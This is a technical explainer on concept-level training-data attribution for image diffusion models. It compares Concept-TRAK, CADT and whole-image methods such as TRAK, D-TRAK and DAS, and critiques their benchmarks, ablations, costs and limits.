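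Concept-TRAK's perfect score on eyeglasses is its most impressive result here, because glasses are so rare. Its score of 1.00 on "male" must reflect more than the glasses. In CelebA, 79% of people with glasses are men, and roughly two thirds would still be men after removing those who are smiling, so a ranking based only on glasses would score about 0.67 on "male".

The smiling scores deserve the least weight. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images, about sex on 23 and about smiling on 141. Because they disagreed about smiling on roughly one image in seven, a ranking that scores 0.90 may contain no real errors.

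It is also unclear how many generated pictures each held-out score is based on. Park and colleagues say they averaged over 16 per combination, but all 20 individual held-out scores, across the shapes and the faces, are exact tenths. Averages over 16 pictures would almost never all be exact tenths, whereas the score of a single picture with ten ranked images always is. The scores on seen combinations don't show this pattern. If each held-out score does come from one picture, one more or one fewer correct training image changes it by 0.10, so the gap between 0.80 on shape and 0.90 on colour means nothing. The larger gaps would still be meaningful. If each image had a one-in-three chance of being correct, eight correct out of ten would happen by chance only about 1 time in 300.

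### Why seen combinations hide the problem

Almost any sensible method does well on the seen combinations of shapes, and on faces DAS slightly beats Concept-TRAK, 0.96 to 0.92. For a generated blue circle, the training set contains thousands of blue circles. A method can rank them first because they resemble the whole image, and each counts as correct for both colour and shape, so the method never has to separate the two.

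A ranking can have high precision and still put the images in the wrong order. Suppose the training set in the pencil-drawn Pikachu example, where the query gradient is (3, 1), also contains two pencil drawings of Pikachu. One is a richly shaded landscape in which Pikachu is small, with gradient (3, 1), and the other is a quick sketch that shows Pikachu large and clear, with gradient (1, 4). The whole-image query scores the landscape 10 and the sketch 7. Both outrank the dog and both contain Pikachu, so precision is perfect. But the object query, (0, 1), scores the landscape 1 and the sketch 4. If the company that owns the character wanted to know which drawing the model learned more about Pikachu from, the whole-image ranking would wrongly point to the landscape.

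This matters because popular generators learn from hundreds of millions of web images, and many of the combinations that people request will be in that data. Held-out combinations make the failure visible, but it probably happens with other combinations too.

### Which concept wins

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the red-triangle experiment, again training on 10,000 images of triangles and circles with no red triangles. Their images were 32 by 32 pixels instead of 64 by 64, and their network was a U-Net, an older design than Park and colleagues' diffusion transformer. This time D-TRAK matched the colour almost perfectly but missed the shape. Only 1% of its ten highest-ranked images were triangles, compared with all of them in the earlier experiment.

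DAS's precision@10 on shape fell from 100% to 37%, and TRAK's was 34%. If the three combinations were equally common in the training set, about a third of randomly chosen images would be triangles, so neither method did much better than chance. Zhang and colleagues describe both methods as leaning towards shape, which is true in comparison with D-TRAK. Their own method, CADT, scored 92% on shape and 94% on colour.

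The two experiments run the same test on nearly the same data, but D-TRAK gives opposite results. This is unsurprising given the two-parameter example, because the dominant concept depends on the sizes of the gradients and the curvature of the loss, which both change with the network and its training. Neither paper isolates the cause, which could be the network, the image size, the training procedure or the settings of the attribution methods. A user therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that whole-image methods always favour one kind of concept, such as shape, colour or style.

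Results for paintings are similarly unstable. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings, generated cats and dogs in the styles of those paintings, and traced the generated images back to the training images. With two styles, between 85% and 95% of the whole-image methods' top ten matched the style of the generated picture, but no more than 4% contained the right animal. With five styles, the style scores fell to between 17% and 21%, about the same as the 20% a random ranking would get if the styles were equally common.

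| Method | Style, 2 styles | Animal, 2 styles | Style, 5 styles | Animal, 5 styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 88% | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| D-TRAK | 85% | 2% | 21% | 0% |
| Journey-TRAK | 95% | 1% | 17% | 3% |
| DAS | 85% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| CADT | 100% | 6% | 89% | 15% |

Journey-TRAK is a variant of TRAK that attributes the steps in generating a picture. The test is small, with 11 usable pictures for the two-style set and 30 for the five-style set. The low scores for animals are hard to blame on the methods. Stable Diffusion could draw cats and dogs before it was trained on these paintings, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the images it learned from may not be among the candidates. Even CADT, which is designed for single concepts, mostly failed to find the animals.

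### Averaging over many pictures

Whole-image methods can avoid much of this problem, at least for global attribution, simply by generating many pictures that share the concept and differ in everything else, then averaging their query gradients. In the two-parameter example, suppose an oil painting of Pikachu has a query gradient of (−3, 1). Averaging it with the pencil drawing's (3, 1) gives (0, 1), which is exactly the object query. Real styles don't cancel this exactly, but the more the style varies from picture to picture, the more of its contribution cancels. Anything else the pictures have in common will remain in the average.

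Park and colleagues tried this in an appendix, where they call it set-level attribution. For the coloured shapes and the faces, they fixed one concept, chose the other attributes at random and averaged over 256 generated pictures. They also used a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the example images from which a generator learned a new object or style. For this, they averaged over 256 pictures made from the benchmark's prompts, which put the new concept in various settings. They gave Concept-TRAK the same 256 pictures, so the comparison is fair. The scores are again precision@10.

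| Benchmark and concept | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes: shape | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes: colour | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CelebA-HQ: each of the three attributes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exemplars: objects | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Exemplars: styles | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Exemplars: average | 0.91 | 0.895 | 0.89 |

Most of Concept-TRAK's advantage disappears. D-TRAK, which was no better than chance on individual faces, now finds all three attributes perfectly, and it beats Concept-TRAK on the coloured shapes. On the exemplars, the three averages differ by no more than 0.02. The whole-image methods are better at finding the sources of objects, and Concept-TRAK is better with styles.

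Some of the improvement may not come from cancellation. When the concept is "red" and the shape is random, about half of the 256 pictures show red circles, which are in the training set and which whole-image methods already handled well. The averaged test is therefore easier than the original one, in which every picture was a red triangle. The results for faces also don't show which method is better, because all of them reached the maximum.

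Averaging fails when the pictures all share a second concept. In another set of tests on Stable Diffusion, Park and colleagues generated all 256 pictures from the same full prompt, such as "cat in the style of graffiti art". Every picture had both the cat and the graffiti, so averaging could not cancel out either one. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged whether each highly ranked training image contained the concept. For cats and dogs drawn as graffiti or stained glass, DAS and D-TRAK both scored 0.925 on style and zero on the animal, and TRAK scored 0.85 and 0.125. Concept-TRAK scored 0.95 on style and 1.00 on the animal.

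Park and colleagues conclude that whole-image methods are biased towards style, but their next experiment only partly supports this. It used Pikachu and the Simpsons in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. DAS and D-TRAK again did better on style, scoring about 0.48, against 0.10 or slightly more on the character. But TRAK did better on the character, scoring 0.45, against 0.075 on style. Concept-TRAK scored highest on both, with 0.775 on style and 0.725 on the character.

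These two experiments don't show how well averaging would work with better prompts. Someone looking for the sources of "cat" could ask for cats in photographs, cartoons, mosaics and oil paintings, and average over all of them, as Park and colleagues did with the attributes of the faces. This takes extra work but isn't especially difficult, and an ordinary method with varied prompts may be good enough for a developer who wants to find the training images behind a concept in general.

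Averaging doesn't help with local attribution. For a character in a generated advertisement, it would find the images from which the model learned to draw the character in general, and might rank the sources of that particular version much lower. One could regenerate the advertisement in many styles and try to keep that version of the character, but the new prompts will usually change the character too.

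## How does Concept-TRAK rank images for one concept?

Concept-TRAK isolates a concept within each picture by comparing the model's predictions with and without that concept. It therefore works even when there is only one picture to explain, whereas averaging needs many pictures to cancel whatever they don't share. The method, which Park and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps TRAK's formula but computes the query and training gradients from new loss functions.

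### A loss made from a nudge

To get the query gradient, Park and colleagues write down what the network would predict if it were slightly more likely to produce the concept, then work out which parameter changes would bring its prediction closer to that. The more direct approach, taking the derivative of expected concept presence itself, would take a lot of computation because the calculation would have to run back through every step of the sampler.

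A reward $R(x_t)$ expresses "the right thing" as a number, which is higher for better noisy images. The gradient of the reward with respect to $x_t$ is the change to the noisy image that would raise it fastest. Since the network predicts noise for the sampler to remove, raising the reward means subtracting this gradient from the prediction. The nudge to the prediction is therefore $u=-s\,\nabla_{x_t}R(x_t)$, where $s$ is a positive strength, and the loss is

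$$\ell(x_t;\theta)=\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+u\,]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\,\big\|^2$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, short for stop-gradient, makes the software treat everything inside the brackets as a fixed target. Without it, the two copies of $\epsilon_\theta$ would cancel, and the derivative would only describe how to change the nudge. With it, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-2\,u^\top\,\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

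The ordinary diffusion loss and D-TRAK have gradients of the same form, but the ordinary loss replaces $u$ with unpredictable noise, and D-TRAK replaces it with the whole prediction. Park and colleagues object that D-TRAK's version isn't a learning target for any particular training image. The nudge $u$ contains no fresh random noise and can express a single property.

A standard result about fine-tuning justifies the nudge. A model fine-tuned to maximise a reward $R(x)$ while staying close to its original distribution $p(x)$ produces each image $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\exp(R(x)/\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to the original. The nudged prediction approximates the fine-tuned model's prediction without training that model.

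### The reward for a training image

On the training side, the reward is the log-likelihood that a noisy state leads back to the training image $x_i$. The reasoning is that extra training on a photograph would make the model more inclined to produce that photograph. Computing the likelihood exactly would mean considering every clean picture that the noise could be hiding. Park and colleagues replace all of those pictures with the network's single best guess, $\hat{x}_0$, and assume that the likelihood falls off with squared distance:

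$$\log p(x_i\mid x_t)\approx-\|x_i-\hat{x}_0\|^2+\text{constant},\qquad \hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The approximation comes from diffusion posterior sampling, a technique for restoring damaged images. Its gradient shows how to change the noisy image so that the network's guess looks more like $x_i$.

Using one guess is least accurate when there is a lot of noise. If a noisy image could equally well have started as a picture of a cat or a dog, the best guess is a blurred mixture of the two. The distance from that blur to a photograph of a dog is a poor measure of how likely the dog is.

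The ordinary loss also depends on which random noise the software adds to the training image. Concept-TRAK avoids this with deterministic inversion, which runs the DDIM sampler backwards. DDIM normally turns noise into a picture, with no randomness after the starting noise. Run backwards, it uses the network's own predictions to carry a training image to higher and higher noise levels. The same image always passes through the same noisy states, so the gradients are repeatable, but they come from one noisy version at each level instead of an average over many. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect estimate would need infinitely many random draws.

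Park and colleagues found by trial and error that applying classifier-free guidance during inversion improved the results for the coloured shapes. They suspect that guided inversion removes the concept from the training image, so that the nudge then points towards putting it back, but they leave the analysis to future work.

### The reward for a concept

For a concept in words, the reward is $\log p(c\mid x_t)$, the log-probability that the noisy image fits the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the nudge becomes a guidance vector,

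$$u_c=s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-)\,]$$

where $c$ is the prompt with the concept and $c^-$ the one without it. The network makes both predictions for the same noisy image, so they share its layout and much of its content. No guess at the clean picture is necessary here.

In an earlier version of the paper, Park and colleagues point out that other researchers use the same loss to train concept sliders, which are small add-ons that turn a property such as age up or down in a generator's pictures. In effect, Concept-TRAK computes which way the parameters would move at the start of training a slider for the concept, then looks for training images that move them in a similar direction.

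A classifier can supply the reward instead. The software then differentiates the classifier's output with respect to the noisy image, backpropagating through both the classifier and the generator. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Any differentiable score would work, including an image-quality score.

For preference pairs, Park and colleagues write the reward's gradient as a sum of squared-distance terms, evaluated at noisy versions of the preferred image $x^+$ and the rejected one $x^-$. The squares cancel, which leaves, for each noisy version,

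$$-\nabla_{x_t}\|\hat{x}_0-x^+\|^2+\nabla_{x_t}\|\hat{x}_0-x^-\|^2=2\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\hat{x}_0\cdot(x^+-x^-)\big]$$

The "concept" in a single pair is the difference between the two images, taken pixel by pixel or in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses. If the preferred picture has a dog on the left and the rejected one has a dog on the right, the nudge will be towards dogs on the left, even if people chose the picture for its lighting. Averaging over many pairs should remove much of this effect. Park and colleagues derive the classifier and preference versions, but their tests use prompts or class labels.

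### Joining the two gradients

The influence score has the usual form, with $g_c$ as the gradient of the concept loss and $g_i$ as the gradient of the training-image loss. Writing out both gradients gives

$$\mathcal{I}(x_i,c)=g_c^\top H^{-1}g_i=4\,u_c^\top J_c\,H^{-1}J_i^\top u_i$$

where $J_c$ and $J_i$ are matrices that describe how each parameter affects the network's predictions for the two noisy images. A positive score means that a little more training on $x_i$ would also move the model towards the concept.

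The matrices are needed because the two nudges apply to different pictures. A Pikachu in the corner of a training image and another in the middle of a generated one may have no pixels in common, so comparing $u_c$ with $u_i$ directly would miss the connection. The network uses many of the same parameters to draw both, so Concept-TRAK compares the nudges through those parameters.

### Moving along the surface of plausible images

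Park and colleagues explain the method's success with a hypothesis about geometry. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Plausible images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of possible images. Moving along the surface might turn a pencil drawing of a dog into one of a cat, while moving off it leads to static. Noisy images also lie close to a surface, with a different surface for each noise level.

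According to the hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions along these surfaces. A noise prediction also has a large component that points from the noisy surface back towards the clean one. This component removes static and carries little information about what the picture shows. The ordinary loss mixes the two components, whereas the nudges should consist mainly of movement along the surface. If so, a match between the nudge for a concept and the nudge for a training image would reflect their content.

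The support for this is uneven. On the training side, it comes from a mathematical argument in earlier work on image restoration, which depends on assumptions about the shape of the surface. For concepts, Park and colleagues cite studies that found meaningful directions of this kind. They also show both kinds of nudge at several noise levels. Clear structure is visible in these illustrations, but they don't measure how much of either nudge lies along the surface.

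The new losses also remove random noise from the gradients, which would improve the rankings whatever the geometry. This is a simpler explanation for good rankings, so they don't confirm the geometric one. A more direct test would split each nudge into its two components and compare the rankings each produces.

### One query from start to finish

In one benchmark query, a learned token, $\langle V\rangle$, stands for a particular snake from a set of exemplars, and the generator has drawn it as a tattoo. The candidates are the exemplars and 100,000 images from LAION. Concept-TRAK first processes each candidate as follows:

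1. Invert the image through a series of evenly spaced noise levels.
2. At each level, predict the noise and compute the guess $\hat{x}_0$.
3. Differentiate the squared distance between the guess and the real image to get the nudge.
4. Put the nudge into the loss and compute the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.
5. Divide this gradient by its length, so that every noise level counts equally, then average over the levels.

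TRAK's random projection then compresses the result for storage. These steps don't depend on a particular concept, such as tattoos or snakes, so the stored gradients can be reused for any concept.

The query compares "a tattoo of $\langle V\rangle$ snake" with "a tattoo of snake":

1. Start from random noise, fresh for a global query or reused from the picture for a local one.
2. Pick a noise level at random and run the sampler until it reaches that level.
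3. Predict the noise in this half-finished picture under both prompts, and subtract one prediction from the other.
4. Use the difference as the nudge, compute the gradient of the loss, and divide it by its length.
5. Repeat for other noisy states (1,024 in this benchmark) and average.

The method compresses the query gradient with the same random projection, multiplies it by the inverse of the curvature matrix, and takes its inner product with each stored gradient. It then ranks the images by these products. The curvature matrix may not have a stable inverse, so the software first adds a constant to its diagonal, usually a tenth of the matrix's average eigenvalue. Too large a constant would greatly reduce the weight of directions with low curvature, which can change the ranking considerably.

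Both prompts contain "tattoo", so a photograph of a tattooed arm should score low. The exemplars should score high, and some images of unrelated snakes may too if their markings resemble those of $\langle V\rangle$.

### Which parts make the difference

Park and colleagues added the components to TRAK one at a time and tested each version on 48 samples from this benchmark. They measured recall@10, the share of the known correct images ranked in the top ten.

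| Version | Recall@10 | Gain | Depends on the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK with the ordinary diffusion loss | 0.04 | – | – |
| + concept loss | 0.261 | 0.221 | Yes |
| + training-image loss | 0.335 | 0.074 | No |
| + deterministic inversion | 0.564 | 0.229 | No |
| + normalisation at each timestep | 0.955 | 0.391 | No |

Plain TRAK did better than chance, since a random ranking would put any given exemplar in the top ten only about once in 10,000 tries. The largest single gain came from normalisation, which divides each gradient by its length. The concept loss, the only part that depends on which concept the user wants, accounts for 0.221 of the total gain of 0.915.

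These shares depend on the order in which Park and colleagues added the components. Normalisation might have helped much less without the concept loss, because better-scaled gradients would still have described the whole tattoo. The concept loss might have contributed more if it had been added last. The gain from the training-image loss equals three to four of the 48 samples, too few to be sure that it helped. This is a problem for the geometric hypothesis, which relies on that loss to isolate movement along the surface.

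The ablation's first step may also combine two changes. Plain TRAK traces one finished picture, while Concept-TRAK's benchmark settings average the concept gradient over 1,024 noisy states from random starting noise. If the ablation used those settings, some of the first gain came from averaging, which also helps whole-image methods a lot.

Normalisation probably helps so much because gradients vary widely in size. In the two-parameter example, the query for the object is (0, 1). A plain photograph of the object with gradient (0, 2) scores 2, and a cluttered image with gradient (40, 10) scores 10. Once both gradients are scaled to length 1, the photograph scores 1 and the cluttered image about 0.24. Without normalisation, a few images with very large gradients could fill the top ten of 100,000 candidates for many different queries.

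However, the cluttered image's score of 10 might have been correct. Influence is supposed to measure how much the concept would weaken without a training image, and an image with a large gradient may have a large effect. Normalising favours images that are mostly about the concept over images from which the model learns more about it, along with many other things. This suits someone looking for clear examples of the concept, but it is less suitable for dividing payments among artists, because the scores no longer estimate how much each artist contributed.

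There is some evidence that normalisation also helps to find the training images that influenced an output. TID, the whole-image method, was tested by removing images and retraining. When Liu and colleagues put the gradient sizes back, its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.783. The effect is much smaller than in the Concept-TRAK ablation, but it comes from a test of influence. Normalisation is also useful for video. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) notes that longer clips have larger gradients, which biases attribution towards them, so it scores clips by the similarity of their normalised gradients.

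### Did the other methods get the same help?

If normalisation and inversion also help whole-image methods, a fair comparison should include versions of those methods that use them. The Concept-TRAK paper mentions neither in its description of the baselines. Park and colleagues did tune the baselines' diagonal constant on the exemplar benchmark, trying values from 10,000 times smaller to 10,000 times larger than the recommended one, and reported each method's best result.

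Liu and colleagues report that DAS normalises the projected gradient at each timestep, while D-TRAK does not. If Park and colleagues kept DAS's original procedure, their comparison with DAS is fairer than those with TRAK and D-TRAK, because DAS already had part of the benefit of normalisation.

It is unclear how much of Concept-TRAK's lead comes from isolating the concept and how much from cleaner gradients. Running the full method with an ordinary whole-image query in place of the concept loss would answer this, and would take little compute with the training gradients already stored. This doubt does not undermine the basic idea, because a whole-image method could not rank images separately for colour and shape even with normalisation.

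### What it costs

For the 100,000 LAION images, Concept-TRAK's preparation took 32 H100 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for TRAK. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to extra operations, including inversion and guidance. Each query then took 3 minutes, compared with 1 minute for TRAK, and each concept in a picture needs its own query.

The unlearning method needed 1.2 GPU-hours per generated picture on a pool of the same size, according to the earlier version of the paper. At that rate, Concept-TRAK uses less compute in total after about 28 pictures. For all 400 generated pictures in the benchmark, it would need about 52 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for unlearning.

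Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of training images. At the same speed, a collection of 400 million images, the size of LAION-400M, would take 128,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six days on 1,000 GPUs. A company that trains large generators could afford this, but few artists could. Preselecting candidates with a faster search would reduce the GPU-hours needed, but Concept-TRAK could not recover a source that the search missed.

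### Technical limits

Concept-TRAK requires the model's parameters and its training images, so people who only have access to a commercial generator through a website can't run it. That includes most people with a copyright complaint. They would have to persuade the company to run the analysis, or a court to order it.

Concept-TRAK also needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right way. If the generator barely responds to the extra words, the difference between its two predictions will be small and may be mostly error. Normalisation makes this worse by scaling up the gradient from a nearly meaningless difference to count as much as any other. The same could happen at high noise levels, where fine details are barely detectable.

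The derivation is weaker for pictures made with classifier-free guidance, as most Stable Diffusion pictures are, because it drops a term under an assumption that Park and colleagues describe as strong. Exaggerating a concept and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then exaggerating the concept, so adding a nudge to the prediction is no longer exact. Normalisation corrects errors in a gradient's length, but not in its direction.

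Zhang and colleagues also criticize the use of a single score, because it doesn't show when during generation a training image matters. They computed Concept-TRAK scores for generated butterflies on CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnail photographs in 100 classes, and found 12 pairs of training butterflies with nearly equal scores. The two images in a pair could contribute at quite different timesteps. The network's internal responses to them also differed, with a median distance of 0.656, compared with 0.451 when the same image received different noise.

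This shows that the score leaves something out, but not that the ranking is wrong. Any two photographs of different butterflies would probably produce somewhat different responses, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their pairs with pairs whose scores were far apart. They also list Concept-TRAK among the methods they compare with CADT, but their results tables have no row for it, so their experiments don't independently check its accuracy.

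All of Concept-TRAK's tests on a large generator use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. The choice is practical because researchers have had access to both the model and its training data, but image generators have changed a lot since then. The tests on shapes and faces involved a newer design, LightningDiT, a modernised diffusion transformer, but only in small models that make tiny images.

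Many recent generators combine a transformer with flow matching, which usually trains the network to predict a direction between noise and image instead of the noise itself. Liu and colleagues show how to convert between the common kinds of prediction, so computing the difference between predictions for two prompts should still be straightforward. No one has tested whether that difference isolates a concept as well in a large modern model.

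*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), the closest work on video, separates motion from appearance by giving more weight to the moving parts of each clip when computing gradients. This method needs no contrast prompt, but it works only because software can detect where motion occurs in the frame. A drawing style has no such location, so attributing it would still require something like Concept-TRAK's pair of prompts.

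## What other methods isolate a concept?

Concept-TRAK uses gradients to separate a concept from the rest of a picture. Other methods look for the concept in the network's hidden activations, in one part of the picture, or in a watermark added beforehand. Several need less computation or less access, but their scores don't always estimate influence.

### Comparing responses inside the network

CADT, short for Concept Attribution through Dynamic Trajectories, is the closest relative of Concept-TRAK. Both run the generator twice on the same noisy image, with different conditions. Concept-TRAK subtracts one noise prediction from the other, whereas Zhang and colleagues subtract the activations of the hidden layers. For layer $\ell$, the difference is the network's response to the concept:

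$$R_\ell(x,t)=H_\ell(x_t,t,c)-H_\ell(x_t,t,c^-)$$

$H_\ell$ is a grid with one number for each position in the picture and each channel (a feature that the layer computes). To isolate colour, $c$ might be "red triangle" and $c^-$ "blue triangle", so that the effect of shape largely cancels.

CADT computes this response at a series of timesteps, for the generated picture and for every training image. It then summarises each response in two ways:

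1. The size of the response in each channel, averaged over all positions and put on a logarithmic scale.
2. The direction in which the response changes from one timestep to the next. CADT divides the change by the change in the (logarithmic) ratio of signal to noise, then scales the result for each channel to length 1. This leaves only the pattern of change across the picture.

It repeats the measurement with several draws of noise and gives less weight to patterns that differ between them. All these numbers together form the image's descriptor, and the score compares the descriptors of the generated picture $q$ and the training image $x_i$:

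$$K(q,x_i)=\sum_b w_b\;h_b(q)^\top\,(Z_b^\top Z_b+\lambda I)^{-1}\,h_b(x_i)$$

Each $h_b$ is one block of the descriptor, such as the directions for one channel at one timestep, and $Z_b$ stacks that block for all the training images. The weights $w_b$ make size and direction count equally overall. The inverse matrix adjusts for covariance. If fifty numbers in a block always rise and fall together, a plain comparison counts their shared pattern fifty times, and the matrix reduces that pattern's weight. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

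This formula has the same form as TRAK's but uses activations instead of gradients, so the score measures how similar two responses are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the score also equals a weight in a regression that reconstructs the generated image's descriptor from those of the training images. They can calculate exactly how much worse the reconstruction becomes without one training image's descriptor. But this calculation doesn't change the generator, so it doesn't estimate what the model would have learned without that image.

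The difference is clearest for a photograph that was never in the training set. A gradient-based score would still estimate the effect of adding the photograph to the training data. CADT would score the photograph highly if the network responded to it as it does to the generated picture, but that score would only mean that the two are alike.

CADT may also miss a concept that appears in different places in the two images, because the second part of its descriptor keeps a separate number for each position and the score compares the images position by position. Deep layers reduce this problem because they divide the picture into fewer, larger areas. Concept-TRAK largely avoids it by comparing images through the network's parameters.

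### How well CADT finds the right images

Zhang and colleagues tested CADT on 59 classes from CIFAR-100, 45 of animals and 14 of plants. They trained a generator on photographs labelled only as animal or plant. They then generated 370 pictures and used a classifier to assign each a fine class, such as trout, and a superclass, such as fish. The table gives precision@5 among 26,500 training images. The last row is calculated from CIFAR-100's usual five classes per superclass.

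| Method | Fine class | Superclass |
|---|---|---|
| CADT | 21.68% | 50.59% |
| D-TRAK | 18.54% | 45.30% |
| TRAK | 15.30% | 41.35% |
| DAS | 1.62% | 11.95% |
| Journey-TRAK | 1.95% | 10.76% |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 1.7% | 8.5% |

CADT scores about five points higher than D-TRAK for superclasses and three points higher for fine classes. But a method can do well on this test without isolating a concept, because a training image counts as correct if it shows the same kind of animal or plant as the generated image, and whole-image methods can find such images. The result does show that the network's response to a label as broad as "animal" contains some information about which animal is in the picture.

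Much of CADT's performance seems to depend on which timesteps it uses, a choice that has little to do with its central idea. Using only the size of the response, it scored 13.73% on superclasses. Adding directions raised this to 31.57%, and the two adjustments for reliability raised it to 35.24%, still below TRAK. The full method scored 50.59%, so the remaining gain must come from something else, presumably the choice of timesteps, which the ablation was also meant to test. In a separate analysis of the coloured shapes, the most useful timesteps were between 300 and 100, when the picture is already fairly clear.

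CADT did best on styles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 12,500 paintings in five styles, generated new paintings in each style, and checked whether the highest-ranked training paintings had the same style. CADT's precision@10 was 100%, against 94.5% for DAS, 84.4% for TRAK and 62.6% for D-TRAK. With only two styles, every method scored above 95%. So whole-image methods can find a style when no other concept is involved, but they did no better than chance on the same five styles when the pictures also had to contain a cat or a dog.

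The perfect score may come partly from the style labels, and looking those up would score 100% by itself. Zhang and colleagues compute the training descriptors once and reuse them for every query, which suggests that they process each training image with its own label. If so, two Baroque paintings will have similar descriptors partly because the network received the word "Baroque" both times.

The same question arises in the experiment with animals mislabelled as plants, where CADT was much better at finding genuine plants than mislabelled animals. The table below gives precision@5 on both groups for CADT and for two alternative scores that Zhang and colleagues tried with the same descriptors. The first scales the kernel to remove differences in length, and the second is plain cosine similarity, which also drops the covariance adjustment.

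| Method | Mislabelled animals | Genuine plants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADT | 38.27% | 95.46% | 66.86% |
| CADT, scaled kernel | 40.86% | 95.68% | 68.27% |
| CADT, cosine similarity | 52.54% | 94.27% | 73.41% |
| D-TRAK | 35.68% | 84.11% | 59.89% |
| TRAK | 21.95% | 82.05% | 52.00% |
| Random "plant" label (approximate) | 39% | 61% | 50% |

The last row shows the expected score for picking images labelled "plant" at random, assuming the experiment's 20% mislabelling rate refers to the animal photographs. Mislabelled animals would then make up about 39% of everything labelled "plant". CADT's high average comes from the genuine plants, and if that assumption is right, it was no better than random picking at finding the mislabelled animals.

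Cosine similarity did much better on the animals and lost only about one point on the plants. Most of the improvement came from dropping the covariance adjustment, since scaling alone added less than three points. One possible reason is that the difference between animals and plants affects many activations at once, and the adjustment plays down such shared patterns. Zhang and colleagues present cosine similarity as an exploratory variant and keep the kernel as their method. Their mathematical results about rebuilding descriptors depend on the kernel, but those results don't make it better at finding sources.

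The results tables leave out Concept-TRAK, so they can't show whether it isolates concepts better than CADT. CADT has a practical advantage because it needs only the network's activations and no gradients.

### Tracing a direction inside the network

CADT compares activations and stops there. One can instead use the activations to define the concept and gradients to trace it, as Konz and colleagues did for image classifiers in 2023. They trained 20 copies of a standard network, ResNet-18, on a tenth of the ImageNet photograph collection. For each copy, they proceeded as follows:

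1. Choose a hidden layer, discard everything after it, and freeze the rest.
2. Fit a linear probe to that layer's activations. For snakes, the probe learned from 4,374 images, half of which showed snakes.
3. Treat the shortened network and its probe, $g$, as a complete classifier whose only answers are "snake" and "not snake".
4. Run TRAK on this classifier to score the network's original training images.

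A training image's score for the concept is its average TRAK score over a set of test images:

$$\tau_c(x_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,\tau(x,x_i;\,g)\,]$$

TRAK itself works as usual, combining the 20 copies to reduce randomness, although Konz and colleagues got similar results with only five. The score estimates how much a training image helped the network recognise snakes at that layer, so it is a form of global attribution.

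The method depends on a good probe. Konz and colleagues first tried Broden, an existing collection of labelled visual concepts, but the resulting probes didn't work well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For their second concept, the transition from fine detail to a smooth area, they had only 362 images to train the probe and 20 to check it. They suspected the probe might simply have learned to detect the edges of objects.

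The procedure could also be applied to diffusion models, since they have hidden layers too. But a probe for a generator would have to recognise the concept in images with very different amounts of noise. It would also detect the concept partway through the network, and the later layers might not render it in the image. Concept-TRAK's classifier version avoids the second problem by testing the model's estimate of the final image.

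Kowal and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, developed a similar idea for language models. Their method, Concept Influence, represents a concept as a direction $v$ in a layer's activations and uses the gradient of the activation along $v$ as the query gradient. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. They also show that a series of simplifications greatly reduces the compute needed. The fastest version, Vector Filter, measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while the full method took 1,170. Vector Filter often worked about as well as ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour of interest (for example, bad medical advice and a general tendency towards "evil" answers). It sometimes failed completely when the connection was less direct, as with errors in mathematics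 problems. This makes sense because Vector Filter ignores how an example changes the model. Kowal and colleagues leave tests on models that handle images to future work.

### Sparse features in image models

Sparse autoencoders could supply many such directions without labeled examples. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features inside diffusion models affect one another, earlier work on the image generator FLUX found features of this kind that people could interpret and use to steer its pictures. Neither *DifFRACT* nor the earlier work connects the features to training images.

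The literature on these features often uses "attribution" to mean something other than finding training images. For example, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traces a feature to the parts of an input image that activate it. Its results matter for data attribution because they show how easily people can misname a feature. One feature was most active around open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better. Someone who labelled it "open mouth" would look for the wrong training images.

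The most complete link between sparse features and training data is in the work of Yao and colleagues on models that take images and text and produce text. They calculate a training example's influence on one answer and then divide it among the features. For a feature with activation $r$ in the training example, its share is

$$-\,r\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r}$$

where $P$ is the inner product of the two gradients, adjusted for curvature. A feature that is inactive in the example gets nothing. Because every activation belongs to a word or an area of the image, the method can also show where in the training example the influence comes from. In one case, the influential examples for a picture of medicine contained features for medicine, bottles and the wooden surface underneath.

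To test the method, Yao and colleagues switched off features and checked whether the model's answers changed. On one set of questions about images, switching off the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. This is good evidence that the features matter to the answers, but much weaker evidence about the training examples, because the test didn't involve retraining the model with any of them removed.

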